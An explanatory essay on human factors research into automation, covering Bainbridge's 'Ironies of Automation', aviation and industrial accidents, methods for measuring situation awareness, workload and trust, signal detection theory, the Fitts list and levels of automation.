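# Human Factors Research on Automation and What It Tells Us About Working with AI

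## Bainbridge's argument and the basic terms

Human factors research, or ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the other parts of the systems they work in. The branch that deals with automation studies what happens to pilots, plant operators, clinicians and drivers when a machine takes over part of their job. One of its most cited works is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Forty years later, Google Scholar listed 2,826 works that cite it, according to *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the editorial of an anniversary issue. Some contributors to that issue asked how the ironies apply to AI.

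Human factors research grew out of the Second World War. Factories were turning out aircraft, gun sights and radios in record numbers, and many did not fit the people who had to use them. Thomas Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020) describes displays that operators could not read and controls that small operators could not reach. Government laboratories brought in psychologists, physiologists and doctors to fix the designs. The aircraft industry was probably the first to take the new discipline seriously, because it had little tolerance for pilot error. Carmakers followed, though they made compromises for styling, and the nuclear power industry suddenly took it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

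In the early decades, operators mostly worked the controls by hand. Engineers described this manual control with the same kind of equations they used for the machine, and the models became very good for this one class of behaviour. Computers then changed the operator's job. *What is a supervisory system?* (Nimmo, 2007) gives the example of a polymer plant during start-up, when the material changes and the setpoints (the target values that the controllers hold) have to change with it. Operators used to adjust the setpoints by hand and often overcorrected. From the early 1970s, computers could adjust them instead, while the operator watched.

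Airlines had several motives for automating the flight deck. Wiener and Curry (1980) list cheap microprocessors, the hope of reducing human error, and fuel costs in their NASA report, *Flight-Deck Automation*. Jet fuel rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and one analysis of a large US carrier suggested that burning 3% less fuel could raise profits by 23%. FlightGlobal reported that automation also allowed airlines to operate wide-bodied aircraft without a flight engineer. NASA described the result as an "inadvertent change in the pilot's role".

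### The terms

*Automation* here means a machine or program doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Wiener and Curry pointed out that this includes cockpit warnings as well as autopilots. With an autopilot, the machine flies while the pilot monitors, and a ground proximity warning reverses those roles.

An *operator* is the person responsible for a partly or wholly automated system, such as an airline captain or someone who runs an oil pipeline from a distant control room.

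In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for automation, watches it and intervenes, instead of acting directly. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides this work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A crew that types a route into an inertial navigation system before departure is programming. Wiener and Curry mention one crew that entered its starting position as a northern latitude when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back.

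*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Wiener and Curry show how much thinking goes into monitoring with the example of a fuel check, which involves all three. The pilot reads that the aircraft is flying at 200 miles an hour with 100 miles to go, burns 100 gallons an hour and has 40 gallons left (perception). The remaining half hour will take 50 gallons, 10 more than the aircraft has (understanding). Unless the plan changes, the aircraft will run out of fuel about 20 miles short of the airport (anticipation).

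*Workload* is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. During a difficult manoeuvre to intercept a course, pilots sometimes concentrate on lateral navigation and neglect airspeed entirely. Maintaining situation awareness also takes attention and inference, and *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* treats it as an integral part of the crew's mental workload.

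A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. When a pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the operators in Edmonton thought the alarms indicated a "column separation", a gap in the flow that changes in terrain can cause. Under that mental model, the right response was to pump harder, which they did twice. Barry Strauch reports in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that they held to the wrong explanation for over 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them about the rupture.

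### The cockpit precedent

Three years before Bainbridge, Wiener and Curry asked whether cockpit automation might already have gone past its optimal level. They credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain, despite its false alarms, but they were troubled by a set of accidents in which automatic equipment had played a part.

In March 1979, a Swift Aire turboprop had just left Los Angeles when a device meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. The device responded as if the right engine had lost power, but in fact a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was the one still driving the aircraft. The plane ditched in the Pacific, and people died.

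Wiener and Curry had much less evidence about loss of skill. They knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it, and relied on what people who trained pilots told them. One training manager wrote that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training time. Wiener and Curry listed as open questions how fast manual skills fade and how much practice would preserve them.

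### The argument

Bainbridge cites Wiener and Curry, but her own background was in the process industries, where she had studied operators since the late 1960s. She was also writing after the Three Mile Island accident. Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems, because investigators had found operator errors among the causes.

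Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient and should be designed out of the system. Her first objection is that designers make errors too. She thought these could be a major source of operating trouble, but conceded that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them because they are hard to interpret. Her second objection, which the rest of the paper builds on, is that the designer leaves the operator whatever tasks he can't work out how to automate. He doesn't choose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together. They consist of monitoring the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, taking over from it or calling someone who can.

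An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly at the target, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge had several studies to support this contrast, but she asserts without evidence that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how large a correction to make and when. If she is right, an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. He will have to wait for feedback after each action, and when the process swings he will not know whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own last correction. Something is probably already wrong with the process, or he would not have had to take over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

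Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators can invent a strategy for a strange situation only if they know the process well, and how easily people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge supports this point by asking readers to think of a school subject they once passed an examination in. Such knowledge also grows only through use and feedback, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reports "some concern" that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

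The last requirement is a current picture of the process. Bainbridge argues that this picture consists less of readings than of conclusions the operator has already drawn from them, such as what the process is about to do and how he plans to respond. The picture takes time to build, and she says manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of what the process is doing. She gives no source for this habit and doesn't say how many plants had it, but it is telling that even operators in full practice want this time. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry gets none of it and acts on minimal information.

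Strauch connects this part of Bainbridge's paper to a cruise ship accident. The second mate took the watch without knowing that the captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system and widened its steering limits. When the ship began to turn too sharply, he disengaged the system and steered by hand, which made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation, but she attributed it to faded manual skill. By Strauch's account, the mate's trouble came at least as much from not understanding the ship's current state, because he had held the watch for only a few minutes.

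The other task left to operators is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

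Even if attention were no problem, the operator would still be checking a machine that was installed because it does the job better than he does. It decides faster than he can, weighs more variables and applies its criteria more exactly, so he cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge, at some higher level, whether they look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear what he can judge them by. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it is strongest where a result is as hard to assess as it is to produce. It applies less well where errors are obvious, since an operator may well see that a tank is overflowing without being able to work out the valve settings that would have prevented it. There was already some experimental support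 for the weaker claim that monitoring makes people worse at catching faults. Strauch mentions an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Bainbridge does not cite, in which people controlling a system by hand detected failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

Bainbridge also thought automation could hurt morale. She considered a job among the worst kinds if it was boring but carried great responsibility, and gave the operator no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility demands. Her evidence on morale is a single plant she knew of, where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

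Bainbridge's paper contains no experiments or accidents, though later writers added accidents to illustrate her argument. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked at cases from three domains and concluded that the ironies were still there, but acknowledged that published cases make it difficult to say how widespread they are. The same caution applies to Strauch's examples, because he picked accidents that illustrate the argument, and takeovers that go well rarely lead to a report.

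### The remedies and their limits

Bainbridge restates the problem as a paradox in which automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. She offers her remedies as suggestions for discussion and usually points out their weaknesses herself.

Operators need alarms first, and if necessary further alarms to monitor those alarms. Without them, no one in a large plant could get to the right place quickly. But a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and aircraft already had many warnings. Wiener and Curry give 188 warnings and cautions for the Boeing 707 and 455 for the 747. Screens can also show the correct values beside the actual ones, but operators will not watch a screen for a failure that almost never happens, and a computer that can generate the correct values could do the comparison itself.

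She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs, reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control with seconds to spare. To make such faults obvious, the automation must detect unusual movements in the variables it is correcting, which gives the operator one more automatic function to depend on.

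If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back to the step where the disagreement began. This requirement can reduce efficiency, since the method people can follow may not be the best one technically. Checking the computer also takes effort. In a study that Bainbridge knew from a conference talk, operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. She rejected staging extra computer failures to keep people alert because she thought they would stop trusting the system.

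How much an operator can achieve by taking over depends on the time available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight cannot do that. If a failure unfolds over several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, only an automatic response will do, and Bainbridge says that where engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Between these extremes, thoroughly drilled manual responses can gain time, provided that the operators practise often and the designers know every category of failure. These conditions are hard to meet.

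Bainbridge proposed that operators preserve their skills by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and suggested simulator training as the alternative. Wiener and Curry noticed that many airline crews had reached the same idea on their own and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to aim at general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to her own discipline, which tends to treat human variability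 as a liability, although few of its usual solutions would work without it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in operator training.

In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge considers how a computer might support a person who stays in control. She found the Fitts list method, which assigns each task to whichever of the two does it better, insufficient because it ignores how they work together. Support also has drawbacks, because people who follow advice react more slowly than people acting on their own plan and get no practice in thinking. She speculates that operators might even learn less about the plant from a display that is very easy to absorb. The person also has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

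Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. Only some of the problems she describes, then, depend on time pressure. An operator with an hour to spare can rebuild a picture of the process, and clumsy control matters less when he can wait for feedback. But extra time does not restore knowledge that has faded from disuse, or enable him to judge which decisions to accept from a machine whose judgement someone preferred to his.

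## How researchers measure performance with automation

To test claims like Bainbridge's, researchers let people get used to automation that works and then make it fail. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a typical experiment with 88 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within range until something broke, such as a valve. Then a red light came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. If they accepted it, the aid carried out the repair.

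The students had already spent about four hours learning the system and finding faults without the aid, and had passed a test on another day. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid correctly diagnosed five faults in half an hour, or twenty in two hours, before it gave a wrong diagnosis. Everyone expected five half-hour blocks, so nobody could tell when the experiment was about to end.

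### Why the first failure matters

Half of the students had also seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of these 44 followed the wrong advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. All the students had heard the warning, but seeing one failure evidently made people more careful than the warning alone did. A researcher who wants to know what people do when automation surprises them therefore gets only one observation per person, because by the second failure they have already seen the automation go wrong.

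This means that experiments need many participants. The difference between 9 and 2 errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it would not have been if one more student in the experienced group had followed the advice. By the standard formula, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in such errors from 20% to 10% (80% statistical power) needs about 200 people in each group.

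Researchers can get more data by making the automation fail repeatedly, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did in 1993 when they compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. But their participants soon learned to expect failures. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) went back to one failure per person and compared people who encountered it early in a 30-minute session with people who encountered it late.

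Performance also depends on how the automation fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, a diagnostic aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. People who lose the aid know they have to make the diagnosis themselves, so an experiment that only switches the automation off may underestimate the danger of bad advice.

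### Measuring what operators know

Performance at the moment of failure does not show what the operator understood beforehand. *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced the best-known way to measure that understanding. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the current situation. In the fuel example from the previous section, the questions might be how much fuel is left, whether it is enough to reach the airport, and where the aircraft will run out. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

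Guidance on SAGAT recommends waiting at least three minutes before first freezing the simulation, spacing freezes three to six minutes apart and asking about 10 to 15 questions each time. Critics worry that participants learn from the questions what to pay attention to. SAGAT also relies on memory, so an operator who knows where to find a value but hasn't memorised it gets no credit. It can't be used in real flight because the aircraft can't be frozen.

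The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks one question at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The participant first signals that he is ready, then answers, and the experimenter times the answer. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, should respond faster. However, the questions add work, and participants can put them off until a quiet moment, so SPAM may miss the moments when situation awareness is worst. In Endsley's 2019 synthesis, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT. Many studies in this field are small, though, so finding no harm is weak evidence that there is none.

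The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) simply asks people to rate themselves after the task. Its short form combines ratings of how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D) and how much attention they had to give (S):

SART = U − (D − S)

SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, and a good result can make them think they understood more than they did. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT found no significant correlation between their scores. Some found that SART scores correlated with confidence or with workload. The link to workload is unsurprising because the SART formula includes demand.

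### Measuring workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means a worse experience on all six scales.

Researchers can average the six ratings or weight them. For the weights, the participant sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times he chose it. An operator who has just spent an hour watching a plant might answer as follows:

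| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 810 |

The unweighted score is 260 / 6, or about 43, and the weighted score is 810 / 15 = 54. The weighted score is higher mainly because it leaves out the low rating for physical demand. Readers who compare two studies need to know which version each one used.

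Workload ratings can also help decide between theories. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, used NASA-TLX and a stress questionnaire to test whether people detect fewer rare signals over time because they stop making an effort. If so, people should not report working hard.

Researchers can use a secondary task to measure workload without asking participants to rate it. Reichenbach and colleagues had their students record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared, roughly twice a minute. Researchers assume that the main task uses up part of a limited capacity, so slower clicks or forgotten readings indicate that less is left over. This only works if participants keep prioritising the main task. If they neglect it in favour of the icon, their workload will look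 lower than it is.

Eye trackers continuously record where a person looks and for how long. Researchers can also measure heart rate and brain activity continuously, but both can change with stress as well as with workload. Some researchers hope to use such signals to measure situation awareness without a freeze. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues tested two methods, recording electrical brain activity from 29 people and changes in blood oxygen in the brain from 24. *Physiological Measures of Situation Awareness in Emergency Care* (2026) still describes the existing measures of situation awareness as either subjective or disruptive. Eye tracking is also limited because people can look at a reading without taking it in. A 2023 review by Zhang and colleagues found ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only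 four reported a significant correlation with at least one eye measure.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers often measure trust by asking participants how much they trust the automation. Reliance is what participants do with it, such as whether they accept its advice and how much they check first. Reichenbach and colleagues measured both. Students who had seen an early failure gave the aid lower trust ratings, but the ratings slowly recovered as it kept getting diagnoses right. These students opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Neither group's checking changed significantly over the session. A researcher who had only the trust ratings might have expected the first group to check less as its trust returned.

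Records of behaviour can also mislead. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice at the end, 5 had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong, so a log of their mouse clicks would have suggested they were diligent. But when the experimenters stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen, 4 of the 5 seemed to have had little or no awareness of what the readings showed.

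### Signal detection theory

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone supervises automation. A person who accepts every diagnosis from an aid that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. Signal detection theory avoids this problem by using separate measures for how well people distinguish faults from normal operation and how readily they report a fault.

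It uses two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real faults that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that he wrongly reports as faults. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. A d' of 0 means that the person is guessing.

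Suppose an operator reviews 200 cases, 40 of which contain a fault. He reports 32 of the faults (80%) and raises 16 false alarms in the 160 normal cases (10%). Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, his d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A second operator reports 22 of the faults (55%) and raises 4 false alarms (2.5%). Her d' is 0.13 + 1.96 = 2.09, which is almost the same.

The two operators differ in their response criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a fault. A common measure of it is

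c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of 0 is neutral, and a positive value means that the person is reluctant to report. The first operator's c is 0.22 and the second's is 0.92. The second operator is slightly more accurate, with 178 correct decisions to the first's 176, but she missed ten more faults. If a missed fault could destroy the plant, the first operator is the better choice. The second needs a reason to report more readily, more than she needs better eyesight or a clearer display.

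Signal detection theory works poorly with the first-failure design. Someone who meets a single failure has a hit rate of either 0% or 100%, and the z-score needed to calculate d' is infinite for both. Researchers can pool a group's answers, but to calculate d' for one person they need many failures, most of which will no longer be surprising.

### Do situation awareness scores predict performance?

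Researchers often judge a new display or training course by whether it raises situation awareness scores. That makes sense only if higher scores go with better performance. Endsley's 2019 synthesis concluded that they do. For each measure in a paper, she gave 1 point if at least one correlation with performance was positive and significant, half a point if the best was marginal, and 0 otherwise. To estimate the size of the relationship, she averaged only the significant and marginal correlations, and got 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. She left out the rest, reasoning that not every aspect of situation awareness matters for every measure of performance, so a weak correlation might only mean that a study had compared an aspect with a measure it doesn't affect.

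Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that this reasoning is circular because Endsley used the results to decide which pairs were relevant. They went back to 38 of her 46 papers and included all 241 correlations reported in detail. The average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results, and 222 of the correlations were below 0.46.

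Small samples explain much of the gap. The median study had 24 participants. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on Endsley's one-tailed test, or 0.27 to count as marginal, so nothing smaller could enter her average from such a study. The points system was also generous. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. But the median paper reported three correlations for each measure, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

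1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Even if situation awareness were unrelated to performance, three such tests would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time.

Bakdash and colleagues did not claim that 0.29 was the true figure. They had taken their papers from Endsley's list instead of searching for all the relevant ones, and 14 papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving details, mostly because the results were not significant. A full meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in situation awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance, compared with 21% for a correlation of 0.46.

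*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a "moderately positive" relationship between situation awareness and performance. Only some of its 265 effect sizes bear on this dispute, because others concern seven factors that might influence situation awareness. A moderate relationship is compatible with Bakdash's estimates, but some researchers still make the stronger claim. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (2025) calls situation awareness "strongly correlated with piloting performance".

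Endsley's point about relevance is reasonable, but Bakdash and colleagues are right about the method, because researchers would have to choose the relevant pairs before seeing the results. The correlation may be so modest because situation awareness matters less than the theory assumes, or because the tests measure it badly, since random error in a score pulls its correlations towards zero. Performance also depends on other things, including the manual skill that Bainbridge stressed, so someone who knows what is wrong may still lack the skill to fix it. Whatever the reason, a display that improves SAGAT scores may not improve performance, so experimenters need to measure both.

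### Laboratories, simulators and the field

Experiments with students let researchers control what goes wrong and recruit enough people for a first-failure design. But the students in the spacecraft experiment had a few hours of training and nothing at stake beyond their €70 payment. The aid also failed far more often than most industrial automation does. Even in the longer condition without an early failure, it was wrong once in 21 diagnoses. An airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail, and no experiment can reproduce that.

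Studies in high-fidelity simulators use professionals and realistic equipment. Professionals' time is expensive, so samples tend to be small, which is a particular problem if each person can be surprised only once. Pilots also know that a simulator session usually includes a failure, and a realistic cockpit does not guarantee that they will think as they would in flight. In *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, Johnson and Buczkowski (2026) call it a "persistent challenge" to test whether simulators create the mental demands of real work.

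Accident reports describe experienced people facing real danger, often in great detail. But nobody can calculate an error rate from the Marshall pipeline case, for example, because it doesn't show how often operators in the same control room had interpreted similar alarms correctly.

Field logs record routine operations as well as accidents. An airline can use them to count how often its pilots disconnect the autopilot and to see what the aircraft does next. But a log rarely shows why a pilot acted or what the pilot believed at the time. Crews may also switch automation off when conditions are difficult, so if flights with the autopilot off have more trouble, the cause may be the weather rather than the missing automation. An experimenter can rule that out by randomly assigning who gets the automation, but an airline can seldom do this on passenger flights.

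## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Bainbridge's designer automated whatever he could and left the rest to the operator. Three decades earlier, ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University had looked for a more deliberate way to divide the work. The US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of air traffic control, paid for their study. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) describes four possible roles for people: none at all, monitoring automatic equipment, performing a few critical functions in a mostly automatic system, or staying in control with help from better displays and computers. To choose between these roles, the psychologists compared what people and machines do well.

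### The Fitts list

Their comparison is now known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It has six entries for people and five for machines. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, or working out a general principle from many observations. Machines were better at fast, smooth and powerful responses, at deduction and calculation, at doing many things at once and at "repetitive, routine tasks". They were also better at storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, because people find it hard to clear their minds of one job before the next.

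Some of these entries rested on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build later.

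Read literally, the list gives each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, but the psychologists also wanted designers to consider cost, training and the upkeep of skills. They had also seen that equipment can affect a job in ways no such list would predict. Most air traffic control centres had new boards for tracking flights, arranged so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore help less and learned little of the controller's job by watching, and the government faced the prospect of opening special schools to train controllers.

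*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) questioned whether people could monitor automation and take over from it, a doubt Bainbridge later shared. The report favored having machines monitor people, for example with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

### Objections to the list

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted all the facts in the existing versions of the Fitts list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote his argument. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, accuracy or storage capacity. But if the designer can describe a human function exactly in those terms, an engineer can generally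 build a machine that performs it better. The comparison therefore pushes designers towards removing the person altogether.

Jordan thought people and machines were complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, whereas machines are consistent but inflexible. De Winter and Dodou point out that this is itself a very short Fitts list, but it leads to a different question about design. In the fuel check from the first section, a computer does the arithmetic better than the pilot, so a designer who only compared the two would give the computer the job. A designer who wanted them to complement each other would also ask whether the pilot still knew enough about the fuel to notice that someone had entered the wrong quantity.

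Fitts later shared some of these doubts. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use that model to build a machine that performed the function as well or better. In his view, if nobody could build the machine, this only showed how much psychologists still had to learn. He said he had fallen into a "trap" by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

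Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, challenged an assumption Jordan had left largely alone, that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. In their view, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The inertial navigation system described earlier, for example, calculated the aircraft's position for the crew but gave them the new task of typing in the starting point. A list of human strengths and weaknesses drawn up before the system arrived could not have included skill at that task. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should stop refining methods for deciding who does what and ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

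This objection is a good reason to keep designing after dividing the tasks, but a weaker reason to stop asking who does what, since every finished system divides the tasks in some way. Gavan Lintern, another human factors researcher, replied that engineers could not take such advice seriously. They have to decide whether to build an automatic function before they can help people get along with it.

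More recently, *The ironies of human factors* traced the problem to Fitts's whole approach, which it describes as an attempt to use training, design and automation to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared to. This description is only partly fair to the 1951 study, whose foreword endorsed the principle that machines should be made for people and repeated a reviewer's warning against using the machine as the only model of human behaviour.

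### A defence of the list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains how people have already divided tasks, rather than as a method for dividing new ones. They judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for models: its assumptions should be plausible, its explanation should agree with what is already known, and it should be understandable, simple, true to existing data and able to predict new cases. They argue that the list does well on all six.

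De Winter and Dodou's main evidence is that real systems divide tasks much in line with the list. Machines usually collect data and handle routine control, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. Critics object that the list omits motivation, cost, learning and the organisation, among other things. De Winter and Dodou reply that adding variables is no merit if the model then fits any possible case. More elaborate methods of allocation tend to apply only to particular systems, and many have not been tested outside the laboratory. Theories about teamwork between people and machines, by contrast, are too vague to refute.

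The list's simplicity probably does explain why people still cite it. As a theory, though, it is circular, because designers automate what machines do well, so a list of what machines do well will resemble what designers have automated. The individual entries are specific enough to be wrong, and de Winter and Dodou concede that some may no longer hold. When they were writing in 2011, computers could already learn from data, win at chess and, under certain conditions, recognise faces better than people. The general rule that machines should do whatever they do better survives, but it is hard to imagine a technology that would refute it. The rule also does not address Bainbridge's complaint that the leftover tasks may not add up to a job that anyone can do. De Winter and Dodou, writing before large language models, also took comfort that artificial intelligence had fallen short of what was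 promised in the 1960s, which left people in charge of the bigger picture.

### From a list to a scale

The Fitts list gives each function either to a person or to a machine, but the two can also share it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Later researchers usually give the levels in roughly this form:

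| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
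| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single step on this scale can matter a great deal. At both level 5 and level 6, the computer suggests an action to a person. If she is busy and does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts in the same way, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which may determine whether she can correct a mistake.

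The scale mostly describes how someone chooses an action and carries it out, but a computer can also do much of the work before that choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Suppose a hospital wants to automate the care of patients whose blood pressure may fall after surgery. Sensors measure their blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. At a low level of automation, a screen shows all the readings and a nurse checks them for signs of a problem. At a higher level, the system sounds an alert when a reading is abnormal, or hides readings that its designers consider irrelevant.

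Next, a person or the system has to work out why the pressure is falling. The system might combine the readings with the patient's record and list several possible causes, such as bleeding, an infection or a reaction to a drug. At a high level of automation, it would give a single diagnosis.

The ten-level scale fits the third stage best. The system could list every reasonable treatment, recommend one, or select one and proceed unless a doctor vetoes it within a minute. Finally, an infusion pump delivers the treatment. A nurse might set the rate and let the pump hold it steady, or the pump might start by itself and adjust the rate as blood pressure changes.

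The hospital can set these levels largely independently of each other. It could automate the diagnosis completely and let a doctor choose the treatment, or let the doctor make the diagnosis and have the system choose the treatment. The choice affects what happens after an error. If the system mistakes bleeding for an infection and a doctor has to choose the treatment, she has a chance to question the diagnosis, though the students in the spacecraft experiment did not always take that chance. If the system goes straight on to the infusion, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

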